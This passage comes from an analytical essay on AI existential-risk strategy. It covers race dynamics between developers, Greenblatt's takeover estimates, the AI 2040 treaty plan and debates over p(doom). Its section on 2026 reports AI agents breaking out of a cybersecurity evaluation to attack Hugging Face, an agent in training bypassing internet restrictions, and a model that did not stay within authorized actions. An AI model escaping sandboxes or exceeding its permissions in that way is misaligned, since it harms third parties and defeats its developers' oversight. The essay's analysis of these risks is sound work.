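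Glover also gives an example in which the excuse clearly fails. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They then begin to feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover answers that when harm comes in degrees, each bandit is responsible for his hundredth of it.

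That answer suits pollution better than AI deployment. If one reckless launch is enough for disaster, the second company to launch adds no further harm, and the first to hold back may prevent nothing. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a case that fits better. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and neither makes a difference because either bullet alone would have killed him. Parfit concludes that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He also warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high.

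Both points show up in some simple arithmetic. Suppose that five companies might deploy unsafely, each with a 37% chance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 90%. If companies now commit themselves one by one to holding back, the forecast falls like this:

| Companies that hold back | Chance of unsafe deployment |
|---|---|
| none | 90% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 60% |
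| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 0% |

The first company to hold back reduces the risk of unsafe deployment by six percentage points, and the last reduces it by thirty-seven. A company that considers only its own effect will therefore see the least reason to hold back when no other company has, even though all five together could eliminate the risk.

The table assumes that when one company holds back, its competitors carry on as before. If companies were perfectly replaceable, the others would step up their efforts to fill the gap, and the chance would stay at 90% until the last company held back. Real competitors probably fall somewhere between these two cases. But even perfect replaceability is only an argument against acting alone. It gives each company a strong reason to want an agreement that covers the others, and a company that cites replaceability while lobbying against such an agreement is not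 taking the argument seriously.

### What a race does to safety

Competitors can also make one another more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, determined by luck, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then avoids disaster with probability s.

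A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. Here e is the enmity between teams. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, where it minds losing as much as it minds disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

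s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or full safety if Δ / e is more than 1. With an advantage (Δ) of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% when enmity (e) is 1, 60% when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.2 or less.

Somebody always deploys in this model, but the conditional risk still ranges from zero to 80%, depending on how much the teams mind losing (their enmity). More competitors usually raise the risk, because they shrink the leader's advantage. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. If two such teams didn't know either team's capability, each would choose a safety level of one half, and the risk would be 50% instead of 67%.

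The paper assumes that a team which takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that it causes one with probability q, so that A's and B's conditional risks can go into the model. Overtaking a fully safe leader then costs the follower an extra risk of q × Δ, and staying behind costs it e. So full safety survives only if

e ≤ q × Δ

With an advantage of 0.2, that means an enmity of at most 0.12 if the teams share A's 60% estimate, and at most 0.01 if they share B's 5%. If enmity is 0.1, teams that agree with A take full precautions and nothing goes wrong, while teams that agree with B race until the leader's safety is down to 0.2. Their risk of disaster is then 4% if B is right and 48% if A is right.

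A's and B's disagreement can't be separated from the deployment forecast they share, because developers' beliefs about the conditional risk help determine how recklessly they deploy. Persuading developers that A is right could make deployment safer, even if it could never prevent deployment.

The model leaves out a team's options to drop out, sign an agreement or ask a government to restrain everyone at once, and in it every precaution slows a team down. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, so the percentages illustrate how the pressure works rather than predict what will happen.

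### The pressure has limits

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argues against giving in to the AI race. She says people in AI safety dismissed slowing down as hopeless before seriously trying to think of ways to do it. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back, sometimes for decades. American regulators stopped human trials of a vaccine against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s. Biologists working on recombinant DNA organized a moratorium on their own research and then accepted rules for it. Countries have barely pursued human genetic engineering, although it might make them more competitive and there is no world government to forbid it.

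None of those technologies attracted nearly as much money as AI does, and a technology is easier to leave alone when few people are making a fortune from it. But the examples do show that competition doesn't always overcome restraint. Grace also questions whether AI is an arms race of the usual kind, in which the side with more weapons is better off. If an AI is likely to kill its owners along with everyone else, building it first is worth very little, and a country that believes this has a selfish reason to slow down even if its rival doesn't.

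Even if she is too hopeful and somebody will certainly deploy an unsafe system, the date can still change. If safety research removes a tenth of the conditional risk each year, a year's delay reduces both A's and B's total risk by a tenth, without changing the 90% chance of unsafe deployment.

A developer's choice can also affect unsafe deployment. Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagines George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. He is offered a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he refuses it, a far more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams uses the story to show that something is wrong with a theory that simply orders George to accept. But in the story, someone will do the work either way, and George's choice still affects who does it. Several AI companies have justified their existence with a similar argument, that a careful developer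 at the frontier is better than a careless one. However, each new careful developer also adds a team to the race, and the model above suggests that this can make everyone less safe.

### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an organization that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has tried to put numbers on how much these things could change. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations with less and less political will to deal with the danger. (His letters have nothing to do with forecasters A and B.)

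- In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years to spend on safety.
- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands further work over to AI systems in a hurry.
- In Plan D, the company as a whole isn't very interested, and a small team inside it does what it can with a little computing power.
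- In Plan E, hardly anyone is making an effort, and the most useful thing to do is to build political will.

He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% in Plan A, 45% in Plan D and 75% in Plan E. A takeover is not quite the same as an existential catastrophe, but for A's and B's purposes it is close.

The premise of unsafe deployment best fits Plans C to E, in which a company goes ahead after at most months of safety work. Even in these cases, by Greenblatt's estimates, whether a small team gets some computing power changes the risk by 30 percentage points. That is more than the 26 points gained by moving from Plan D to Plan A on his 2026 figures, which put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 19% under Plan A. The move would therefore remove 58% of the risk, rather than the 84% implied by his earlier figures, which would require Plan A to go almost ideally. His original analysis favoured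 working mainly on Plans C and D, where much depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

These estimates are Greenblatt's own judgements. He came second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, which is a good reason to take his forecasts of AI's abilities over a year or so seriously, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers. His estimate for Plan A also nearly tripled within a year, which suggests that such estimates are only loosely constrained.

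Reading them as the effects of political will has a further problem. Governments may agree on something like Plan A only after a frightening accident has shown that the systems are dangerous, or only in a world where companies were already fairly responsible. The risk in the worlds where Plan A happens could therefore be higher or lower than the risk that Plan A would produce in the present one. The difference between Plan D and Plan E has the same problem, because a company with a working safety team probably differs in other ways from a company without one.

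### An attempt to write the unlikely plan down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of the most cooperative plan. The group had earlier written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* calls its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

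The plan is largely an answer to "someone else will". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much power as a city. The forecasters think this would find 98.5% of them. All the chips would go to data centres that the other side could inspect. Neither country would have to trust the other, because each could see that its rival was holding back too. China would also have its own reason to sign, since it is behind and the deal would enforce a tie.

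In the mid-2030s both countries would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres, have other AIs monitor them, and use them to work out how to build a superintelligence that people can trust. The plan doesn't stop AI altogether, partly because its makers doubt that a ban would last. Arms control agreements between the United States and Russia held for decades, the last of them expiring in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The remaining 1.5% of chips is another reason to hurry, because a secret project could use them to get dangerously far, though the forecasters calculate that this would take more than a decade.

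Under a treaty, sharing this much information lets each side check that the other is keeping its word, which makes it safe to go slowly. In the race model, teams that can see each other's capabilities take more risks, because they can't make agreements and news that a rival is close behind only gives them a reason to cut corners. If the treaty collapsed, countries would have that reason again, with more chips in the world than before. Bostrom has much the same worry about a pause that lets computing power pile up. The plan deals with this risk by giving each country the means to destroy data centres that the other has built since signing, for example through remote kill switches.

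The people who wrote Plan A expect it not to happen. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the forecasters' range at 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* puts the individual authors' estimates at 3 to 15%. The figures may describe slightly different events, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the project, had already changed his mind once by the time he spoke to Lawfare.

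They recommend Plan A anyway, because even a small increase in its chances could justify a campaign. If Greenblatt's later figures are right, Plan A would cut the risk of takeover from 45% to 19%, so raising the chance of Plan A from 10% to 11% would lower the total risk by 0.26 percentage points. For someone who starts from B's 5% and accepts the same proportional reduction, the total would fall by 0.03 points. Both reductions are small, but so is the cost of a campaign compared with the harm of the world ending. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi, reports that Greenblatt himself thinks the plan is unlikely but still worth pushing for. He adds that partial or badly executed versions would keep much of its value, in which case the benefit doesn't depend on getting the whole treaty.

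Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change on which everything else depends. He thinks it presents a technically clear plan as if it were politically feasible, and cites the forecasters' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Others whose views Zvi collects say that America would never sign, or that China wouldn't. Zvi replies to both, "Not with that attitude". This is glib but has some logic behind it, because an official who says publicly that the other side will never sign also signals something to that side about his own intentions.

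The critics are still right to question whether a treaty is achievable, since refuting the lazy argument doesn't make it so. If the chance of Plan A is 0.1% and no campaign can raise it, people should put their effort elsewhere, perhaps into preparing for deployment instead of preventing it. Public support for slowing AI could make governments more willing to try, though it doesn't determine what they would agree to.

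Even an effective treaty might not be enough. In a discussion of the plan hosted by AI Futures Project, one commenter argued that researchers will probably find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, so controlling giant data centres would only delay it. He also wanted limits on publishing research. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would keep the deal stable once both governments had such an algorithm and could run it in secret. One possible answer was that each would have to be so convinced of the danger that it wouldn't run the system even if it suspected the other was doing so. The commenter thought this would be much harder to achieve than an agreement that each side can check. The difference between A's 60% and B's 5% would matter most in this situation, because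 without inspection only belief in the danger would restrain anyone.

Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues as it is. Even if Plan A happens, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. So he would regard Plan A as greatly improving the odds but still leaving everyone in serious danger.

### What the companies did in 2026

Several decisions that AI companies made in 2026 bear on how far competition dictates what they do.

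In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments. The earlier policy had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change applies the replaceability argument to company policy. It is good evidence that competitors' progress affects what a safety-minded company is willing to promise, but poor evidence that a pause would have achieved nothing, because Anthropic dropped the promise without ever testing it on that scale. The condition about a lead also suggests that a company that would pause if it were further ahead might pause if a government made its competitors pause too.

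OpenAI then did pause some of its training, twice. In July its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold until 28 August. So a leading company could stop some of its most valuable work while its competitors carried on. But the stop was short and came after the attack, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A training pause of a few weeks may change how carefully a company deploys a system, but it is little evidence of whether the company would forgo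 the system.

The second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and said that it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered some uses inside the company as well as training. A deployment can be unsafe without any public release. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from systems still under evaluation. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when to resume.

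The clearest case of a company holding back a product came a week or so later. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after internal tests in which the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Bostrom's case for testing depends on developers who will act on a bad result, and OpenAI did so at some commercial cost. The decision doesn't show that OpenAI will never release the model, or that it would have made the same choice about a less visible fault. A company that shelves a public release may also keep using the model internally.

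All of this is compatible with A's and B's 90% estimates. A few pauses by individual companies, mostly after something had already gone wrong, are what one would expect in a world moving unevenly toward unsafe deployment. But the record is evidence against the stronger claim that nobody's choice can affect how or when unsafe deployment happens.

We can't yet tell from the record how much OpenAI's competitors offset its restraint. Google announced its own new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). For replaceability to hold, Google would have to have launched sooner, or with fewer precautions, than it would have if OpenAI had gone ahead. The order of the announcements doesn't show that it did, since Google can hardly have built a frontier model in two days, and it limited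 access to Argon at first.

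## With deployment taken as given, what does the size of the risk still decide?

Suppose the pauses of 2026 turn out to be exceptions, and some company is very likely to deploy an unsafe system. A and B can then accept their shared 90% estimate and ask what to do about unsafe deployment. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether A and B must first settle the difference between 60% and 5%.

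The pseudonymous forum writer harsimony, whose view came up earlier, makes the case for leaving the size of the risk unsettled. In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, harsimony argues that AI is the most important existential risk as long as p(doom) is above 1%, because nuclear war, pandemics and other threats each seem less likely than that to end in existential catastrophe. Finding out where the figure lies between 1% and 99% would then change little, since people should quickly try as many approaches as possible anywhere in that range. The post also includes a challenge to name a project that someone would firmly rule out if p(doom) were 1 to 10% but would consider if it were 90 to 99%, or the other way round.

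One reader agreed, and compared humanity to a driver whose brakes have failed on a steep road towards a cliff. It matters a great deal whether she has one minute or ten days, but the exact chance that the fall would kill her doesn't matter as long as it is large enough to worry about. That is true if all she can do is try to stop the car. If she can also jump out, at some risk to her life, she needs to know how likely the fall is to kill her so that she can compare the two risks.

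### A project worth funding at one end only

Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind the race model described above, replied that his experience of setting priorities was the opposite. He would rather have robust, widely credible estimates of the risk than billions of dollars to spend on reducing it. Such estimates help funders decide how much to spend on AI compared with other causes, and how good a project must be to deserve funding. The size of the risk can also determine whether an intervention helps or does harm. His main example is racing to build advanced AI. A government that fears what a rival would do with the technology has a reason to hurry, but hurrying makes an accident more likely, so the government needs to know which danger is larger.

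An example with invented numbers shows how the sign can change. A country is going to deploy a powerful AI and can either take its time or hurry. If it takes its time, the risk of a catastrophic accident is q. If there is no accident, there is still a 10% chance that a rival pulls ahead and makes its own rule permanent, which is also an existential catastrophe. If the country hurries, the rival can't catch up, but the risk of an accident doubles.

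With q at B's 5%, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 85.5% if the country takes its time and 90.5% if it hurries. With q at A's 60%, the chances are 36% and 25%. B should therefore want the country to hurry, and A should want it to take its time. Hurrying is the better choice when q is below about 11%, which includes all of harsimony's lower range and none of the upper one. A different chance of a rival's tyranny would move the threshold, but hurrying is the kind of project that meets the challenge.

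Shulman also quoted Holden Karnofsky, then a leading funder of work on AI risk. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) asks how hard people should expect it to be to align AI with human aims, and thinks a well-argued answer would let funders spend much more money productively. If there were good arguments that alignment is very hard, they could fund persuasion and cooperation between countries and companies. If there were good arguments that it isn't, they could speed up whichever countries and companies seem likely to deploy AI wisely. These strategies tend to undermine each other, because speeding up one developer intensifies the race, and promoting caution mostly slows developers already inclined to be careful. Karnofsky thinks some actions help either way, but that a clearer answer would open up many more.

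harsimony was not convinced, and replied that a p(doom) above 1% is enough to settle the sign of most interventions, because ideally even that much risk would persuade everyone who builds or regulates AI to be very careful. That is a good answer when caution costs only money or time. It doesn't work when caution lets in another danger of similar size, which is exactly what people who favour racing believe.

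Another commenter, Dagon, pointed out that people don't agree on even the order of magnitude of the risk, or on whether a figure of 1% covers the next ten years or the next eighty. Dagon added that the largest risk isn't always the best one to work on, because its size has to be multiplied by how much a person can change it. harsimony accepted both points and agreed that it would be better to claim that precision beyond an order of magnitude doesn't matter. A's 60% is twelve times B's 5%, so their disagreement matters even by that standard.

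### Points, multiples and bits

The starting level of risk might still be irrelevant if what matters is how much a person can change it. harsimony argued that it is irrelevant, on the grounds that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both make the expected value of the future ten times larger.

The arithmetic is wrong for the first change. Reducing p(doom) from 10% to 1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, a factor of only 1.1. (The risk falls tenfold, which may explain the mistake.) Reducing p(doom) from 99% to 90% does multiply the chance of survival by ten, from 1% to 10%. But each change adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival. If a future with humanity in it is equally valuable in both cases, the two changes are worth the same, as harsimony concluded.

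However, the drops from 10% to 1% and from 99% to 90% are mirror images around 50%, and the same amount of progress can produce a much larger drop in between. This is easier to see with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Going from 10% to 1% divides the odds of catastrophe by eleven, and so does going from 99% to 90%. Starting from 50%, the same reduction in odds would lower the probability to 8.3%, a fall of nearly 42 percentage points instead of nine.

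Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used log-odds to explain why he and Eliezer Yudkowsky can value the same research so differently. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the best-known pessimists about AI. Christiano imagined a spectacular success in which researchers find a practical way to understand what an AI system knows about the world, and other hard problems begin to look easier too. His estimate of the risk might then fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would think the risk had halved, while Yudkowsky would think it had fallen by about a hundredth. Measured in log-odds, though, both changes are close to one bit (1.2 for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky). Christiano separates the question of how much the research helps to solve the problem from the question of how likely it is that humanity is doomed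 anyway, and he doesn't think the real disagreement is about the first.

A reader illustrated this with a combination lock in the dark, where nobody can see how many dials it has. Two people who learn that the first digit is 3 have made 3.3 bits of progress, whether the lock has three dials or ten. Another reader asked whether thinking in log-odds had ever helped in a real conversation, and noted that nobody seemed to have numbers rigorous enough to calculate with. This objection is fair, because laboratories don't measure their output in bits.

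In at least one model, the same research is worth the same number of bits to everyone. Suppose that AI will be safe only if alignment research reaches a certain quality, and that nobody knows exactly how good the research will be. The pessimist thinks the required quality is very high, while the optimist thinks it is modest. If the uncertainty about the research follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails, each unit of improvement adds the same number of bits to the log-odds of success, wherever the required quality lies.

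So people with very different estimates could agree on which of two alignment projects is better, because the one worth more bits lowers the risk further from any starting point. But they would disagree about how much it is worth, since in Christiano's example the same success lowers the risk by ten percentage points on his estimate and by one on Yudkowsky's. Anyone deciding between alignment research and some other kind of work has to compare those percentage points.

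### Prevention or preparation

The obvious alternative for A and B is to try to stop the deployment they both expect. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same. Prevention, perhaps a campaign for a treaty, lowers the chance of unsafe deployment from 90% to 80%. Preparation, perhaps alignment research and better monitoring, leaves that chance at 90% but halves the odds of catastrophe if deployment happens.

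If q is the conditional risk, prevention lowers the total risk by 10% of q. Preparation lowers the conditional risk from q to q / (2 − q), and 90% of that reduction counts towards the total:

| Conditional risk | Prevention saves | Preparation saves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (B) | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 60% (A) | 6.0 points | 15.4 points |
| 87.5% | 8.75 points | 8.75 points |
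| 99% | 9.9 points | 0.9 points |

Prevention becomes steadily more valuable as the risk rises, because each deployment it avoids would have been more dangerous. If preparation halves the odds of catastrophe, its value rises until the conditional risk is about 59%, almost exactly A's figure, and then falls. At 99%, it lowers the risk only to 98%.

A and B would therefore both choose preparation, but they would disagree about how much to spend on it. Under the threshold formula, A should be willing to spend up to 15.4% of the loss from a catastrophe, and B up to 2.2%. A forecaster who puts the conditional risk at 99% would prefer prevention and spend at most 9.9% of the loss on it. Her limit is lower than A's, even though she puts the risk higher than he does.

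Neither ranking follows from the order of magnitude of the risk. A's and B's estimates differ by a factor of twelve, yet they agree on what to fund. A's 60% is within a factor of two of the other forecaster's 99%, but he puts the chance of survival at 40% and she puts it at 1%. On the log-odds scale, A is closer to B (4.8 bits) than to her (6.0 bits).

The 87.5% threshold depends on how much a campaign can lower the chance of deployment. If the best campaign could lower it only from 90% to 89%, preparation would be the better choice up to a conditional risk of 98.9%. Almost everyone should then prepare, and the size of the risk would affect only how much they spend. If a campaign could lower the chance of deployment to 60%, the ranking would change at 50%, and A would choose prevention while B chose preparation. So people who believe that unsafe deployment is nearly impossible to prevent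 have reason to favour the same kind of work, even if their estimates of the danger differ widely.

A funder who can afford both programmes should allow for the overlap between them. On A's numbers, prevention alone lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, but by only 4.3 once preparation has made deployment less dangerous. The logistic curve is another assumption. If uncertainty about research follows a normal distribution instead, work that halves A's odds of catastrophe lowers the risk by 2.8 points for B rather than 2.2, and by 1.7 points for the forecaster at 99% rather than 0.9. All three forecasters would still make the same choices.

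MIRI's recent history resembles the bottom row of the table. It worked on technical alignment for most of its existence, but MIRI (2024) expected policy and communications to become a higher priority than research, and *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) confirmed the change. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, puts its leaders' estimate of the risk at about 99% and says their goal is to stop research on human-level AI entirely. He writes that they know this will probably fail but consider it the least hopeless plan available. Someone with a lower estimate could reasonably see the same plan as a waste of effort that should go into alignment.

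Someone who replied to Herd's post warned against inferring too much from a person's p(doom). A person with a high p(doom) might still expect government involvement to make things worse, and a person with a low one might think it would reduce the risk even further. In the table's terms, they disagree about how many points each programme saves at a given level of risk. A real funder would have to replace the assumed 10 points for prevention and one bit for preparation with estimates, which may be as uncertain as the conditional risk.

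Averaging different estimates can also mislead. Suppose an official thinks A and the 99% forecaster are equally likely to be right, which makes her estimate 79.5%. With that figure, preparation appears to save 12.2 points, well above the 8.0 for prevention. But she thinks the conditional risk is either 60% or 99%, and preparation achieves almost nothing if it is 99%. Averaging what preparation would save in the two cases gives 8.2 points, barely more than prevention.

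This supports Froolow's advice, mentioned in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*. Froolow, another forum writer, modelled the uncertainty in each step of Carlsmith's argument. He recommends that funders prepare at least two strategies, one for a high-risk world and one for a low-risk world, instead of a single strategy for a medium risk that may not describe either. He also wants them to spend much more on finding out which world they live in.

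### When success looks out of reach

Even if a forecaster who puts the risk at 99% has chosen the right programme, nearly everything she could do alone would change the risk so little that it may seem pointless.

Yudkowsky addressed this in an essay published on 1 April 2022 and presented as MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that it is difficult to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested aiming instead to help humanity die with more dignity, which he defined as better log-odds of survival. By that measure, a project that doubles a small chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, however small the chance was. Yudkowsky half-pretends at the end that the essay is an April Fool's joke, but people who know him had heard him say most of it at other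 times.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* gives the psychological argument. People who care about an outcome but see no decent chance of achieving it often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. Ideally they would change how they react to long odds, but few manage to. Dignity is a goal they can reach, and pursuing it leads to the same work.

Despite the name, Yudkowsky wasn't recommending resignation, since giving up doesn't improve the log-odds of survival. But the size of the risk did affect how hard he worked. He wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, that this had partly burned him out, and that he was now taking some time off. Working harder at 50% makes mathematical sense, because a small gain in log-odds adds about 25 times as many percentage points to the chance of survival when the risk is 50% as when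 it is 99%.

Log-odds are a poor guide to some choices between gambles. One commenter compared a plan that gives a 0.5% chance of survival for certain with a plan that is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%. The second plan is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. But averaging its two possible log-odds gives the equivalent of a certain 0.32%, so someone who maximizes average log-odds would choose the first plan. Such a person might also refuse free information if it would show that the chance was higher or lower than it had seemed. Good's theorem shows that someone who maximizes expected value has no reason to refuse it.

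Yudkowsky replied that over the long run people should maximize the probability itself, and that dignity is a guide to the steps along the way. He compared this to gambling with a limited bankroll, where someone who expects many more chances to bet should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, because a loss would leave him nothing to bet with later. Likewise, if safety requires many improvements that multiply one another's effect, it makes sense to collect them one at a time, even though no single one moves the probability much. This is a reasonable defence of dignity as a habit of mind, but it implies that anyone making a large, final choice should go back to ordinary probabilities.

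Many readers disliked the phrase, which for most people refers to terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, proposed an alternative in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The expression comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. If she is far enough behind, playing to limit her losses will almost certainly fail, so she should work out which draws could save her and play as if one is coming, even if it probably isn't. Ladish thinks the strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's, but that describing it this way is much better for keeping people motivated.

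A commenter in a related discussion gave a numerical example. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the first AI to dominate the world will resemble today's systems, and only a 1% chance that such an AI will turn out well. If a brilliant researcher can double that 1% to 2%, she adds 0.75 percentage points to humanity's chance of a good outcome. Suppose also that a neglected type of AI has a 10% chance of dominating first, and that her work could raise its chance of turning out well from 10% to 30%. That would add 2 points, so she should work on the less likely scenario.

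Her choice depends on the size of the risk. Going from 1% to 2% is about one bit of progress. If she shared A's estimate of a 60% risk from today's kind of system, one bit of progress there would be worth almost 13 percentage points, compared with 2 from the alternative. Focusing on an unlikely scenario where success is possible makes sense when the likely scenarios are nearly hopeless, but A doesn't think they are.

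This reasoning is easy to abuse. Yudkowsky warned in his essay against arguing that some clever scheme must work because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. People rarely stop at one such assumption. They assume away each new obstacle, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being real. Someone who assumes away three obstacles, each with a 20% chance of being absent, is planning for a situation with a probability of 0.8%. Yudkowsky added that desperate schemes are usually harmful as well as useless, and that they take resources from people preparing to use any good luck that arrives.

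Ladish agreed that people shouldn't pin their hopes on something comforting but improbable. But he thought it was legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts would probably never come together. His critics replied that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a card player knows what is left in her deck. Someone who believes his plan is the only hope may do something reckless, such as sabotaging a rival's work, and destroy opportunities he never noticed. One commenter noted that if one of the outs is that things are less bad than they seem, sensible play is better than a desperate gamble. Another doubted that the advice would work for a hundred people without a shared leader, because they would pursue different outs and get in one another's way.

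It is also much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people who follow the advice badly could outweigh many who follow it well. Ladish conceded that this was a legitimate concern, but he thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to think of good plans. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated because Yudkowsky had said that every plan would fail. Ladish also admitted that he didn't know of any outs himself. He was working on some things that an out might require and hoping that someone would come up with a good one.

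B has much less need for either slogan. With a conditional risk of 5%, things will probably go well, and B should mainly avoid making them worse. A desperate measure that slightly improves the odds when the risk is 99% could be a terrible mistake if B is right, because it could jeopardize a 95% chance of success. Whether a drastic gamble is worth taking therefore depends a good deal on the size of the conditional risk, which harsimony thought was unimportant.

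### The reasons behind the estimate

Yet Yudkowsky wishes people would stop exchanging estimates of p(doom). The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons. He wants a separate estimate of the risk for each course of action people might take, not one overall figure. He says that people with the same figure may have very different ideas of how AI works, and that most lack the forecasting training that would make their answer meaningful. He adds that forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it. In practice, he thinks, people now use the number to signal their identity, much like an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly declined to give an interviewer his own estimate because he wasn't confident in it and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

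One commenter compared these conversations to two party guests who each have a list of numbers and tell each other only the average. If both say "seven", they will probably assume they agree, although their lists may have no numbers in common. Before they spoke, they were at least aware that they had no idea what was on each other's lists.

Other readers defended giving numbers. Words like "probably" mean different things to different people, and numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. One reader argued that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should be able to say roughly how likely it is. But he said the overall estimate depends on the variables that matter for decisions. He finds it more useful to estimate the risk given a particular level of precaution and particular facts about how AI systems behave, much as Greenblatt did for his five plans.

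Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. This would reveal more about their reasoning, but readers found problems with it too. He doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, or how much risk it could leave and still count as preventing extinction. Several measures might also be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. And people's answers, like their p(doom), would depend on how they expect AI to develop, and two people might not realize whether they share those expectations.

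The post suggests separating the question of how hard it is to build a superintelligence safely from the question of how competently humanity will go about it. Herd came to think the second question explains much of MIRI's pessimism. Optimists tend to imagine a good team that thinks the problem through, while MIRI's leaders expect rivalry, poor communication and corner-cutting. These leaders have suggested that humanity could easily fail even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

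The source of the risk can matter more than its size. Suppose A's 60% comes entirely from expecting companies to be careless with safety methods that work. Compulsory inspections that prevented half of the resulting catastrophes would lower A's total risk by 27 percentage points. Another forecaster, C, also puts the conditional risk at 60%, but only because he thinks nobody will find a method that works. Inspectors can't enforce a method that doesn't exist, so C expects no benefit from inspections. If B's 5% comes from carelessness, B expects them to lower the total risk by 2.25 points, and so has more reason than C to pay for them.

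## Do people who disagree about the risk want different policies?

B's support for inspections shows that someone who thinks the risk is low can still want regulation. In 2025, two groups with very different expectations about AI tried to find out how much they could agree on.

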